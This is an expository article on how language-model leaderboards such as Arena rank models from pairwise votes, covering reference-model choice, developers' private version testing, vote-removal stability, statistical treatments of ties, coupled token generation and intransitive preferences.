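Evaluators usually think more about the choice of judge model than about the choice of reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the two choices matter about equally, and that the reference often matters more. In their summary table, the best judge's all-pairs ranking had a tau of 0.514 with Arena's ranking and the worst judge's had 0.333, a difference of 0.181 (misprinted as 1.81 in the paper's text). In the full lists, replacing o3 with the best reference raises agreement with Arena by 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge.

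The claim that the choice of reference model and the choice of judge have comparable effects is better supported than the claim that the reference matters more. The best and worst of 22 reference models will usually lie further apart than the best and worst of five judges because there are more of them. o3 also accounts for much of the range. Without it, the gap between the best and worst reference shrinks to 0.13–0.20.

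The case for mid-table reference models is also weaker when human votes are the standard. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Qwen3 235B was one of the three worst reference models at reproducing the all-pairs ranking (0.844), but it had the second-highest agreement with Arena (0.571), higher than that of the all-pairs ranking itself (0.495). A mid-table reference reliably reproduces the judge's all-pairs ranking, but that ranking may not match human preferences. The only firm conclusion from the human ranking is that o3 is a poor choice of reference model.

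Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to hold for commercial judge models, though they used none. They also assume that preferences are transitive on average. If they are not, that is another reason a ranking can change with the reference model.

### Reference models with a meaning of their own

An extreme win rate is a problem only if the reference model is used just to rank other models. Sometimes the comparison with the reference model is itself of interest. A researcher who has trained a model further wants to know whether it improved on the earlier version, and a company about to replace a product wants to know how often users will prefer the new answers to the old ones. If the new model wins 95% of comparisons with the old one, the company has learned this more directly than it would have by using a mid-ranked reference model.

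A win rate against one reference model doesn't show how an assistant would compare with other models. Two papers may each report that a model trained with a new method won 70% of comparisons against its starting model, but if the starting models were different, the two figures can't be compared.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues base their advice on this distinction. If there is a natural reference, such as an existing method that a new one is meant to improve on, researchers should compare models with it and draw no conclusions about other pairs. With up to three models and no natural reference, they should compare all pairs, since comparing three models with each other takes no more comparisons than comparing each with an outside reference. With four or more, they should first decide whether they need a full ranking. A paper that proposes a method and a version of it that uses less compute may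 need only two or three particular win rates.

An evaluation needs a reference chosen for convenience only when it ranks many models in full. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using existing leaderboards to rule out the strongest and weakest candidate references, testing the rest on a small sample, and publishing the share of informative prompts with the results. Even with only ten prompts and at least three models, their estimates correlated at more than 0.86 with the values from the full benchmark, and the strongest and weakest models consistently ranked among the three least informative references.

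### How a reference model ages

A well-chosen reference model becomes weak as newer models overtake it. AlpacaEval began in 2023 with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and its second edition switched to a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. The first edition of Arena-Hard used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. The second, from 2025, uses o3 Mini for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing.

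Win rates against an outdated reference model separate good models poorly. If P beats the reference on 97% of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and Q beats it on 95%, then both beat it on at least 92% of the prompts. The ranking of P and Q therefore depends on the remaining prompts, at most 64, on which the old model happened to do well against at least one of them.

Replacing the reference with a stronger model makes differences between strong models easier to detect again, but the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Suppose a model beats the old reference 90% of the time, and the new reference beats the old one 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model trails the new reference by 130 rating points, so its score should fall from 90% to about 32% although the model has not changed. Converting old scores in this way assumes that each model has a single strength,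 so rerunning the older models against the new reference is safer.

The right reference also depends on which models the evaluator wants to tell apart. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that "mediocre" means mediocre relative to the models being tested, so an evaluator who wants to rank only leading models needs a stronger reference. o3 Mini was an excellent choice for their 22 models, but it would probably rank near the bottom among the leading models of late 2026.

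### In a pool, the opponents replace the reference

Arena's rating calculation has also included a "reference model", but the term means something different there. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena fixed the rating of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points to set the position of the scale. This choice has no effect on the ranking. The ranking can change depending on which models are in the pool, how often each pair meets, and on which prompts.

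A plain average of win rates over the pool of opponents is the easiest summary to distort. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that evaluators can raise a model's average by adding many slightly weaker models to the pool. Bradley–Terry ratings adjust for the strength of the opponents, but the adjustment is only as accurate as the formula's description of that strength.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's pool favoured a few large developers. They analysed 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study after one of their own models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena, then called LMArena, disputed many of the findings.

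#### Private versions

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025. Meta's tests came just before it released Llama 4. Since Arena published scores only for models that became public, a developer could test many versions and release only the one with the highest score.

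Choosing the version with the highest score introduces an upward bias even if all the versions are equally good, because the developer keeps the one with the luckiest votes. Suppose 27 identical versions receive 3,000 votes each. Each rating then has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of the 27 ratings is on average about two standard errors, or roughly 13 points, too high.

Singh and colleagues claimed a much larger effect, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that both the simulation and its spread of scores were unrelated to real Arena data, and estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough calculation above supports LMArena on how large the effect of luck is. Still, 11 points would have been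 enough to change the leader in November 2026, when seven points separated the top two models.

Singh and colleagues also ran a test on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but such noise produces the bias when a developer may discard the lower score and keep the higher one.

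LMArena's better argument is that new votes reduce the part of a score that came from luck. If the 3,000 early votes stay in the calculation, another 3,000 after release should halve that excess, and further votes continue to shrink it.

New votes do not remove the advantage a developer gains by choosing a version that Arena's voters really do prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit, because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the best model for Arena's voters may be no better elsewhere. The release of Llama 4 illustrates this concern. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

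Willison also thought that Arena's first response to Singh and colleagues missed the main point. Arena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the released model, but Willison objected that it did not publish the scores of the other versions a developer had tested. A reader who knew how many versions there were, and how they scored, could allow for the luck in the best score.

#### Unequal sampling

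Arena also decides how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues found that a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the share of open models. LMArena said the researchers' figure was 8.8% and its own was 40.9%. The revised paper estimates that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

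If the Bradley–Terry formula is right, unequal sampling does not bias the ratings. It only widens the margins of error for models with fewer votes. If the formula is wrong, the ratings depend on which models were paired, as the example of A, B, C and D showed. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena reweights the votes so that scores "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling rates. Reweighting can make rare pairings count as much as frequent ones, but it cannot supply results for pairs that never met, so for those pairs the ratings still depend on the formula.

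Sampling also affects how much developers learn about Arena's users, because a company that serves its own model sees the prompts sent to it. To estimate the value of these prompts, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% Arena conversations. On Arena-Hard, their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The experiment shows that a model can improve greatly on prompts like Arena's without improving on a different kind of test. It does not show that the model would gain as much on Arena itself, because Arena-Hard, as LMArena pointed out, uses a judge model and a fixed set of prompts.

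#### Removed models

Arena regularly retires models from voting. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones.

A retired model's old results still count, and they become misleading if users' requests change. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B, for example, beat D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. Most of the first 1,000 comparisons used the first kind of task, and the next 1,000 moved towards the second. Removing D halfway produced a completely different final ranking from keeping it throughout, because B's rating still included its wins over D on the old tasks, but B was never compared with D on the new ones. The simulation's win rates are extreme, so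 it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is on Arena.

Retiring models can also split the pool into separate groups. If no model in one group has been compared with any model in another, more comparisons within the groups cannot place them on a common scale. The same happens if one group has won every comparison with the other.

#### The rules since then

Arena has adopted some of the changes that Singh and colleagues asked for. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models in June 2025, and by September LMArena (2025) was recording changes to its method in a public log. The table compares the requests with the rules of April 2026.

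| Request | Arena's rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Not adopted. Arena gives results to the developer privately, and the developer may withdraw a model |
| Limit the number of private versions | No fixed limit. Developers may test several, as far as Arena has capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Sample the pairs whose ratings are most uncertain | Mostly equal sampling of public models, with more for new and leading ones |
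| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena now also marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. Its 2025 reply proposed doing this only for developers with more than ten models in parallel testing, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The 2026 rule applies to all developers but does not specify the number of votes. A developer who lists a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

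A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the rules on private testing. It no longer mentions extra sampling for new and leading models, though it still allows adjustments. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models and about 400 public ones. Leaderboard readers therefore still can't tell how many attempts preceded a given score.

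### Removing a few votes

Another way to test a ranking is to find how few votes must be removed to change it. Huang and colleagues estimated how strongly each vote affects the rating gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ratings to confirm that the order had changed. In a set of 57,477 human votes from Arena, removing two changed which model ranked first.

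The two leading models were both versions of GPT-4, and the two removed votes were losses by the second-placed version to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. (One passage in the paper reverses the order of the two leaders, but removing a model's losses can only raise its rating.) Surprising results like these have the most influence on a rating. Even so, the second-placed model had at least 3,500 votes, and removing two losses would raise its rating by only about half a point. The two versions' ratings must therefore have been almost identical, with a gap many times smaller than their margin of error.

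In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) repeated the test on several of the same datasets with a different search procedure. They also tried reversing votes and adding new ones.

| Data | Votes or games | Removals that changed the leader, Huang and colleagues | The same, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
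| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 |
| Arena, judge model | 49,938 | 9 | 9 |
| Arena, questions about images | about 29,800 | 28 | 50 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 179 |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 |

Both procedures are approximate searches, so each figure is the size of the smallest set the researchers found, and a smaller one may exist. On web development, the two results differ by a factor of ten. Reversing a vote has more effect than removing it, and reversing three of the human Arena votes changed the leader.

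Huang and colleagues suggest MT-Bench is more stable because it has expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. A simpler explanation is that it compares only six models, and the leader, GPT-4, was well ahead of Claude 1. Basketball results involve no careless voters or vague prompts, yet removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changed the top team. This suggests the number of removals needed to change the leader mostly measures how close the top competitors are.

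These are also worst cases, in which someone picks exactly the votes that matter. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed up to 30 Arena votes at random, the overall ranking hardly changed. They also tried a stricter criterion, which required a lower-ranked model to overtake its neighbour by more than the margins of error, and meeting it took about 13 times as many changes on average. On the human Arena votes, reversing the order of the models in 22nd and 23rd place took 2 removals by the ordinary criterion and 19 by the strict one. A leaderboard that reports a range of possible ranks is therefore harder to change by removing votes than one that reports a single leader, though Huang and colleagues found cases where a model lost sole first place after a few removals even in rankings based on such ranges.

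Removing a whole model affects more of the ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model and its votes, 6.2% of the total, from the human Arena data. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one by ten places. But Kendall's tau fell by only 0.03, which means about 1.5% of pairs changed order, and removing any 6% of the votes would cause some of those changes. On MT-Bench, deleting a model removed 30% of the votes but did not change the order of the other five.

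## Ties

Suppose a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons with the reference model, loses 30 and ties 30. Its win rate is 57.1% if the evaluator drops the ties, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 40% if only wins count. Dropping the ties gives the model a lead of 50 rating points, and counting them as half wins gives it 35. The 40% figure has no sensible equivalent in rating points, because the formula would put the model 70 points behind the reference model even though it won more comparisons than it lost. The formula would also put the reference model behind, since it won only 30.

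### What each rule does to a win rate

Dropping ties moves a win rate further from 50% than counting each tie as half a win. If a share t of the comparisons are ties, dropping them multiplies the distance from 50% by 1/(1 − t). With 30% ties, a win rate of 55% becomes 57.1%. The effect is largest for models that tie often, so the choice of rule can change a ranking.

| Assistant | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties dropped | Tie as half a win | Only wins count |
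|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 30 | 30 | 57.1% | 55.0% | 40% |
| Y | 56 | 4 | 40 | 58.3% | 58.0% | 56% |
| Z | 15 | 77 | 8 | 65.2% | 53.5% | 15% |

Z comes first if the evaluator drops ties and last under either of the other rules.

Each rule is a guess about how the judge would have voted if ties were not allowed. Counting a tie as half a win assumes that the judge would have chosen each assistant half the time. Dropping ties assumes that the tied comparisons would have split in the same proportion as the decided ones, 40 to 30 for X. Counting only wins assumes that the opponent would have won every tied comparison. The recorded votes cannot show which guess is right, but an evaluator could find out by showing the judge the tied answers again and requiring a choice.

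Dropping ties raises X's win rate against the reference model from 55% to 57.1%, but it does not strengthen the evidence that X is better. Both figures are about 1.2 standard errors above 50%, because the higher one is based on only 70 comparisons. The same increase in measured advantage probably explains why the top models on Arena all gained about 24 points in the version of the leaderboard that leaves out ties.

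### Why Bradley–Terry has no place for ties

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the probabilities of a win and a loss add up to 1, so a tie has probability zero. Anyone fitting the model to data with even one tie therefore has to change either the data or the formula.

Most evaluators change the data by adding half of each pair's ties to each model's wins. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe this as the usual method in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, and the founders of Arena also used it. It is still common. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) uses it to rank models on fact-checking and calls the adjustment fair and balanced.

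The adjustment treats a tie as evidence that the two models are equally strong. If p is the chance that the first model wins, a tie multiplies the likelihood by √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half. Every tie therefore pulls the two ratings together, and pulls harder the further apart they are. This is reasonable if judges declare ties because the models are close in quality, but less reasonable if they do so because a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" is so easy that even models of different quality answer it equally well.

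### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas

Two older extensions of Bradley–Terry instead change the formula to give ties their own probability. For models A and B with ratings a and b, let α = 10^(a/400) and β = 10^(b/400). The ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that A wins is then α/(α + β).

Rao and Kupper proposed their version in 1967:

- A wins: α / (α + θβ)
- B wins: β / (β + θα)
- Tie: (θ² − 1)αβ / ((α + θβ)(β + θα))

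The tie parameter θ is at least 1, and at exactly 1 the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the parameter in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. A judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive between two items is below a threshold, which is the logarithm of θ.

Davidson's version dates from 1970:

- A wins: α / (α + β + ν√(αβ))
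- B wins: β / (α + β + ν√(αβ))
- Tie: ν√(αβ) / (α + β + ν√(αβ))

In Davidson's model, the tie parameter ν can be 0 or more, and 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to equal the ratio of the two strengths, α/β, and the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of winning and losing. The Rao–Kupper formula does not meet the first condition. Chen and colleagues write 2ν where Ameli and colleagues write ν, so the same data give a value of ν in Chen and colleagues' version that is half the value in Ameli and colleagues'.

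Both formulas can reproduce X's record of 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses exactly. Rao–Kupper does so with θ = 1.87 and α/β = 1.25. The chance of a win is 1.25/(1.25 + 1.87), or 40%, and the lead is 38 rating points. The threshold is 109 points, so a judge would have to perceive a larger difference than that before choosing. For Davidson, α/β is 40/30, or 1.33, and ν is 0.87. The lead is 50 points, the same as when the evaluator drops the ties.

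The same 100 comparisons therefore give a lead of 35, 38 or 50 points, depending on how ties are modeled. If the tie parameters stay at these values, the two formulas also predict different changes in the tie rate as the gap between the models grows.

| Gap in rating points | Ties expected under Rao–Kupper | Ties expected under Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 200 | 23% | 27% |
| 400 | 11% | 20% |

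### How well they fit Arena's votes

Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 statistical models to 1,374,996 Arena comparisons among 129 language models, collected up to September 2024. Ties made up 20.4% of the comparisons. The researchers found that one tie parameter for the whole pool describes ties badly, because some pairs of language models tie much more often than their ratings predict and others much less often.

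Their solution gives every pair of models its own tie parameter. Estimating a separate parameter for each of the 3,455 pairs that had been compared would fit a lot of noise, so they compute each one from a short list of numbers for each model in the pair. The table gives the typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair, with more weight on pairs that were compared often. The held-out comparisons are a random tenth of the data, so only figures in the same column can be compared.

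| Formula | Tie parameters to estimate | Error on all the data | Error on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, one parameter | 1 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Rao–Kupper, 10 numbers per model | 1,290 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Rao–Kupper, 20 numbers per model | 2,580 | 16.8 | 66.4 |
| Davidson, one parameter | 1 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| Davidson, 10 numbers per model | 1,290 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| Davidson, 20 numbers per model | 2,580 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

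With 10 tie parameters per model, the error on held-out comparisons falls by about half, which is good evidence that ties depend on more than the rating gap. With 20, the fit to the original data improves further, but the predictions are no better than with a single parameter. Ameli and colleagues acknowledge this overfitting, but the ranking they present as their main example uses 20 tie parameters per model. They also claim to have reduced errors on ties by two orders of magnitude. That seems to refer to each model's overall share of ties, since the error for individual pairs fell only about sixfold.

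Modeling ties better made little difference to the ranking. Kendall's tau between any two of the 30 rankings was at least 0.96, so at most about 2% of pairs of competitors changed order, and the top of the list was stable. Allowing for correlations between competitors' performances affected the ranking more than the handling of ties did.

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) found less benefit from tie models in *Polyrating*. They fitted several formulas to Arena votes, using training sets of different sizes, and measured the loss on held-out votes. The Davidson model and plain Bradley–Terry, counting each tie as half a win, did almost equally well, and Rao–Kupper did worse than either. The researchers kept plain Bradley–Terry because it is simpler.

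The two results are compatible because Dekoninck and colleagues did not test whether a formula predicts ties. They split each predicted tie probability equally between the two models and scored the result against an outcome of 0.5. Plain Bradley–Terry has an advantage in this test because fitting it minimizes the same loss on the training data.

The near-identical scores also have a mathematical explanation. Differentiating Davidson's log-likelihood shows that its best fit, like the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, makes each model's expected score equal its observed score, with a tie worth half a win. In a round robin, the two methods must therefore rank the models in the same order, whatever the value of ν. Davidson's ratings are further apart, but its formula also allows for ties, and the two effects largely cancel when the ratings are used to predict scores. Using half wins loses little if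 only a ranking is needed. Showing how often users will notice a difference requires a formula that predicts ties, or simply a count of them. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fits both Bradley–Terry with half wins and Davidson to the same comparisons, so readers can see whether the choice matters.

### Do ties carry information about skill?

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the more radical proposal of ignoring ties when updating ratings, arguing that a tie reflects the prompt more than the models. It uses three sets of votes from Arena: 106,000 comparisons of 55 text models, 24,000 of 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 of 17 models that answer questions about images. Ties made up roughly 30% to 40% of each set.

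They went through the votes in chronological order, predicted each result from the current ratings, and then updated the ratings. They counted a small enough gap between the expected scores as a prediction of a tie. They did this once with the ratings updated after ties and once without, but both times they scored the predictions on all comparisons, including ties.

Skipping the updates improved accuracy, in relative terms, by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after each vote, 0.7% for Glicko-2, and 0.5% for TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for matching players on Xbox Live. On the search data, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from using less data.

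Tang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of other comparisons ended in a tie, about 48% of comparisons on the easiest prompts would. The gap between the models' ratings had much less effect. Ties were noticeably rarer only in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, where they were 0.89 to 0.96 times as likely.

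These results show that a tie is poor evidence of equal strength, but not that ties carry no information about skill, partly because the prediction test cannot separate the information in a tie from its effect on the size of the rating steps. In Elo with a constant K, each tie undoes part of the rating gap created by earlier wins. For two nearly equal models that tie 35% of the time, skipping ties makes the average gap between their ratings 1.54 times as large, but the random fluctuations only 1.24 times as large. This makes the order more reliable, much as a smaller K would. Skipping comparisons at random changes neither quantity, so the control experiment does not rule out this effect.

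The gains fit this explanation. Elo and the updating version of Bradley–Terry, which take steps of a fixed size, gained more than Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, which take smaller steps as their uncertainty falls. A clearer test would be to fit Bradley–Terry to all the votes at once, with and without ties, and compare the predictions. Arena's published ratings come from a fit of that kind, so Elo's gain is weak evidence of how Arena should count ties.

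Davidson's formula also predicts a weak link between ties and rating gaps. With the value of ν from the earlier example, it predicts that a gap of 200 points reduces ties from 30% to 27%, a ratio of 0.89. If the widest gaps on Arena were about that size, the observed ratios would be close to this prediction. Rao–Kupper, which predicts a ratio of 0.75, would fit worse.

The prompt does not explain most ties either. The grades for difficulty and subjectivity made no significant difference except at the extremes of the scales. Many of the easiest prompts are probably also among the most objective, so the two risk ratios may largely describe the same prompts.

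Ties measure how much the choice between two models matters. X's record of 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses gives the same evidence about which model is better as a record of 40 wins, 930 ties and 30 losses. But in the longer record, users had a preference in only 7% of comparisons, and the rating lead, with ties counted as half wins, is 3 points instead of 35. An evaluator who drops the ties reports a win rate of 57.1% for both. As Chen and colleagues note, Rao and Kupper objected in 1967 that a model without ties wastes the information in them.

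A large share of ties may mean that two models are equally capable, or that the prompts were too easy to separate them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues recommend that rating systems account for the properties of the prompt, which would address this problem more directly than discarding tied votes.

### When both answers are bad

When an Arena voter rejects both answers, a calculation that uses only wins, losses and ties has to count the vote as a tie or leave it out, although such a vote means something quite different from a tie between two good answers. If two models both give a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, their answers show that neither could be trusted with that question, not that the models have equal merit.

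Dekoninck and colleagues face the same problem when they convert ordinary benchmarks into comparisons. If one model answers a question correctly and the other doesn't, the correct one wins. If both are right or both are wrong, they record a draw. With draws as half wins, the first model's win rate is then

(1 + its accuracy − the other's accuracy) / 2

If a tie counts as half a win, a model that answers 95% of questions correctly has a win rate of 52.5% against one that answers 90% correctly. A model that answers 15% correctly has the same win rate against one that answers 10% correctly. If the two models' errors were independent, both would fail on 0.5% of questions in the first case and 76.5% in the second.

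The perceptual threshold in the Rao–Kupper formula doesn't describe "both are bad" votes well either. A voter may see clearly that one answer is less bad and still reject both. The vote then doesn't record that preference, but a site could record it by asking which answer was better and, separately, whether it was acceptable. Tang, Zhang and colleagues use a single category for draws, so their analysis cannot show whether ties between good answers and ties between bad ones have different causes. Their explanation, that both models succeed on easy prompts, applies only to ties between good answers. Shared failures ought to be most common on hard prompts. Publishing the number of "both are bad" votes for each pair would give readers information that neither a win rate nor a rating contains.

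### Giving both models the same random numbers

Some comparisons end in a win only because of chance in how the answers were produced. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Two identical copies of a model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt, and a judge may prefer one of them.

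Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, propose using the same random numbers to generate both models' answers. Two copies of the same model then give identical answers and always tie, and similar models give the same answer more often than they otherwise would.

Suppose a prompt has one better and one worse answer, and A gives the better one 50% of the time and B 40%. With separate random numbers, A wins 30% of comparisons (0.5 × 0.6), loses 20% and ties 50%. With shared random numbers, A gives the better answer whenever B does and in another 10% of comparisons, so it wins 10%, loses none and ties 90%.

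| Rule | Separate random numbers | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 60% | 100% |
| Tie as half a win | 55% | 55% |
| Only wins count | 30% | 10% |

Corvelo Benz and colleagues count only wins and show that sharing random numbers can then reverse a ranking. Their example has three models and two prompts, again with one better and one worse answer to each prompt.

| Model | Chance of the better answer, prompt 1 | The same, prompt 2 | Average win rate, separate | Average win rate, shared |
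|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| M2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| M3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

M3 ranks first and M1 last with separate random numbers, but with shared ones M1 ranks first, M3 second and M2 last. Corvelo Benz and colleagues take this as a sign that randomness can create an apparent advantage in existing evaluations.

In this example, though, the reversal depends on the tie rule. If ties count as half a win, M1 averages 50.4%, M3 50.0% and M2 49.6%, whether or not the models share random numbers. This ranking matches the order of their average chances of giving the better answer. When there are only two possible answers, sharing random numbers turns equal numbers of wins and losses into ties, so counting each tie as half a win leaves the averages unchanged. When answers can have many levels of quality, sharing can also change the balance of wins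 and losses, so this tie rule would not always preserve the ranking.

The researchers also tested the method on six of Meta's Llama models, three of different sizes and three compressed versions of the largest. Each model answered 500 questions from Arena users ten times. The judge model, GPT-4o, could declare ties. Allowing ties can make a judge model's preferences less transitive. Sharing random numbers increased one compressed version's ties with the original by 24%, and its ties with the other two compressed versions by 11% and 15%. Across all pairs, the published win rates imply that ties rose from about 37% to 39% of comparisons.

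With separate random numbers, the original and that compressed version tied for first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared random numbers, their averages were 36.7% and 35.6%. No models swapped places, but the evaluation now separated these two, leaving the original alone in first place.

The method is most useful for closely related models, such as successive versions from one developer. Sharing random numbers has little effect on unrelated models, because their probabilities differ too much for their answers to coincide. The evaluator must be able to control how each model samples its tokens, and in its present form the method requires the models to share a token vocabulary.

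## Intransitive preferences

Ratings put all models on a single scale. If A is rated above B and B above C, then A is also rated above C, and the ratings predict that A will usually beat C, but real verdicts don't have to follow this pattern.

Hard intransitivity is a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Statisticians call the absence of such cycles weak stochastic transitivity. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, defines it as the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.

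Win rates are softly intransitive when they contain no cycle but fit no single set of ratings. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 in each pairing, so A should beat C with odds of 2.25, or 69% of the time. If A beats C only 55% of the time, the order is still A, B, C, but no ratings reproduce all three win rates. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, a 2021 paper, measures this departure as the distance between the true and predicted log-odds, which is equivalent to 106 rating points in this example.

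A win rate of 55% also violates strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition that Ameli and colleagues describe. Under this condition, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A win rate of 85% would satisfy it but still not fit the formula.

### How consistent judgements produce a cycle

A cycle can arise even if the judge never contradicts itself. Suppose an evaluation has equal numbers of three kinds of prompt, and the judge always ranks the models' answers as follows.

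| Kind of prompt | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A | B | C |
| Creative writing | B | C | A |
| Advice | C | A | B |

A beats B on code and advice, B beats C on code and creative writing, and C beats A on creative writing and advice. Each model therefore beats the next on two-thirds of the prompts. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in the eighteenth century. Three equally large groups of users, each with one of these orders, would produce the same win rates on a single kind of prompt. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for cycles in one language model's choices, that its answers mix several coherent orderings. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters choosing between models, and reports that cycles are widespread.

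If voters ranked everything at random, cycles would be hard to avoid. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses 1 in 18 as the chance that three randomly ranked options form a cycle. Thirty options can be split into ten separate trios, so the chance of at least one cycle among them is at least about 44%.

But models' strengths are not random. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) notes that large intransitivity is rare in real competitions, because a competitor who is good at attack tends to be good at defence. In the table above, by contrast, every model is best at one kind of prompt and worst at another. If more than a quarter of all prompts were of a fourth kind, on which the order is A, B, C, the cycle would disappear. At exactly a quarter, A and C are even, while A beats B and B beats C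 75% of the time. From those two win rates, the formula would predict that A beats C 90% of the time, so soft intransitivity can remain large after a cycle disappears.

Cycles also arise by chance. A judge that flips a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25% of the time.

### What each summary does with a cycle

Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If an evaluator compares every pair equally often, each model wins half its comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same rating. A reader would conclude that the models are evenly matched, although every pair has a clear favourite.

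With unequal sampling, the fit produces an order that depends on which pair the evaluator compared most.

| Comparisons of A with B | B with C | C with A | A's rating | B's rating | C's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | +30 | −30 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | +30 | −30 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | −30 | 0 | +30 |

In the second row, C beats A 60% of the time. But A's rating is 60 points above B's and C's is midway between them, which implies that A beats C 54% of the time.

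If the evaluator never compares A with C, the error is larger, and the fit places A 141 points above C. Elo ratings with a small K settle near the Bradley–Terry values, but a recent run of comparisons between A and B would raise A's rating.

A win rate against one reference model gives three different orders, one for each choice of reference.

| Reference model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
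| A | C (60%) | A (50%) | B (40%) |
| B | A (60%) | B (50%) | C (40%) |
| C | B (60%) | C (50%) | A (40%) |

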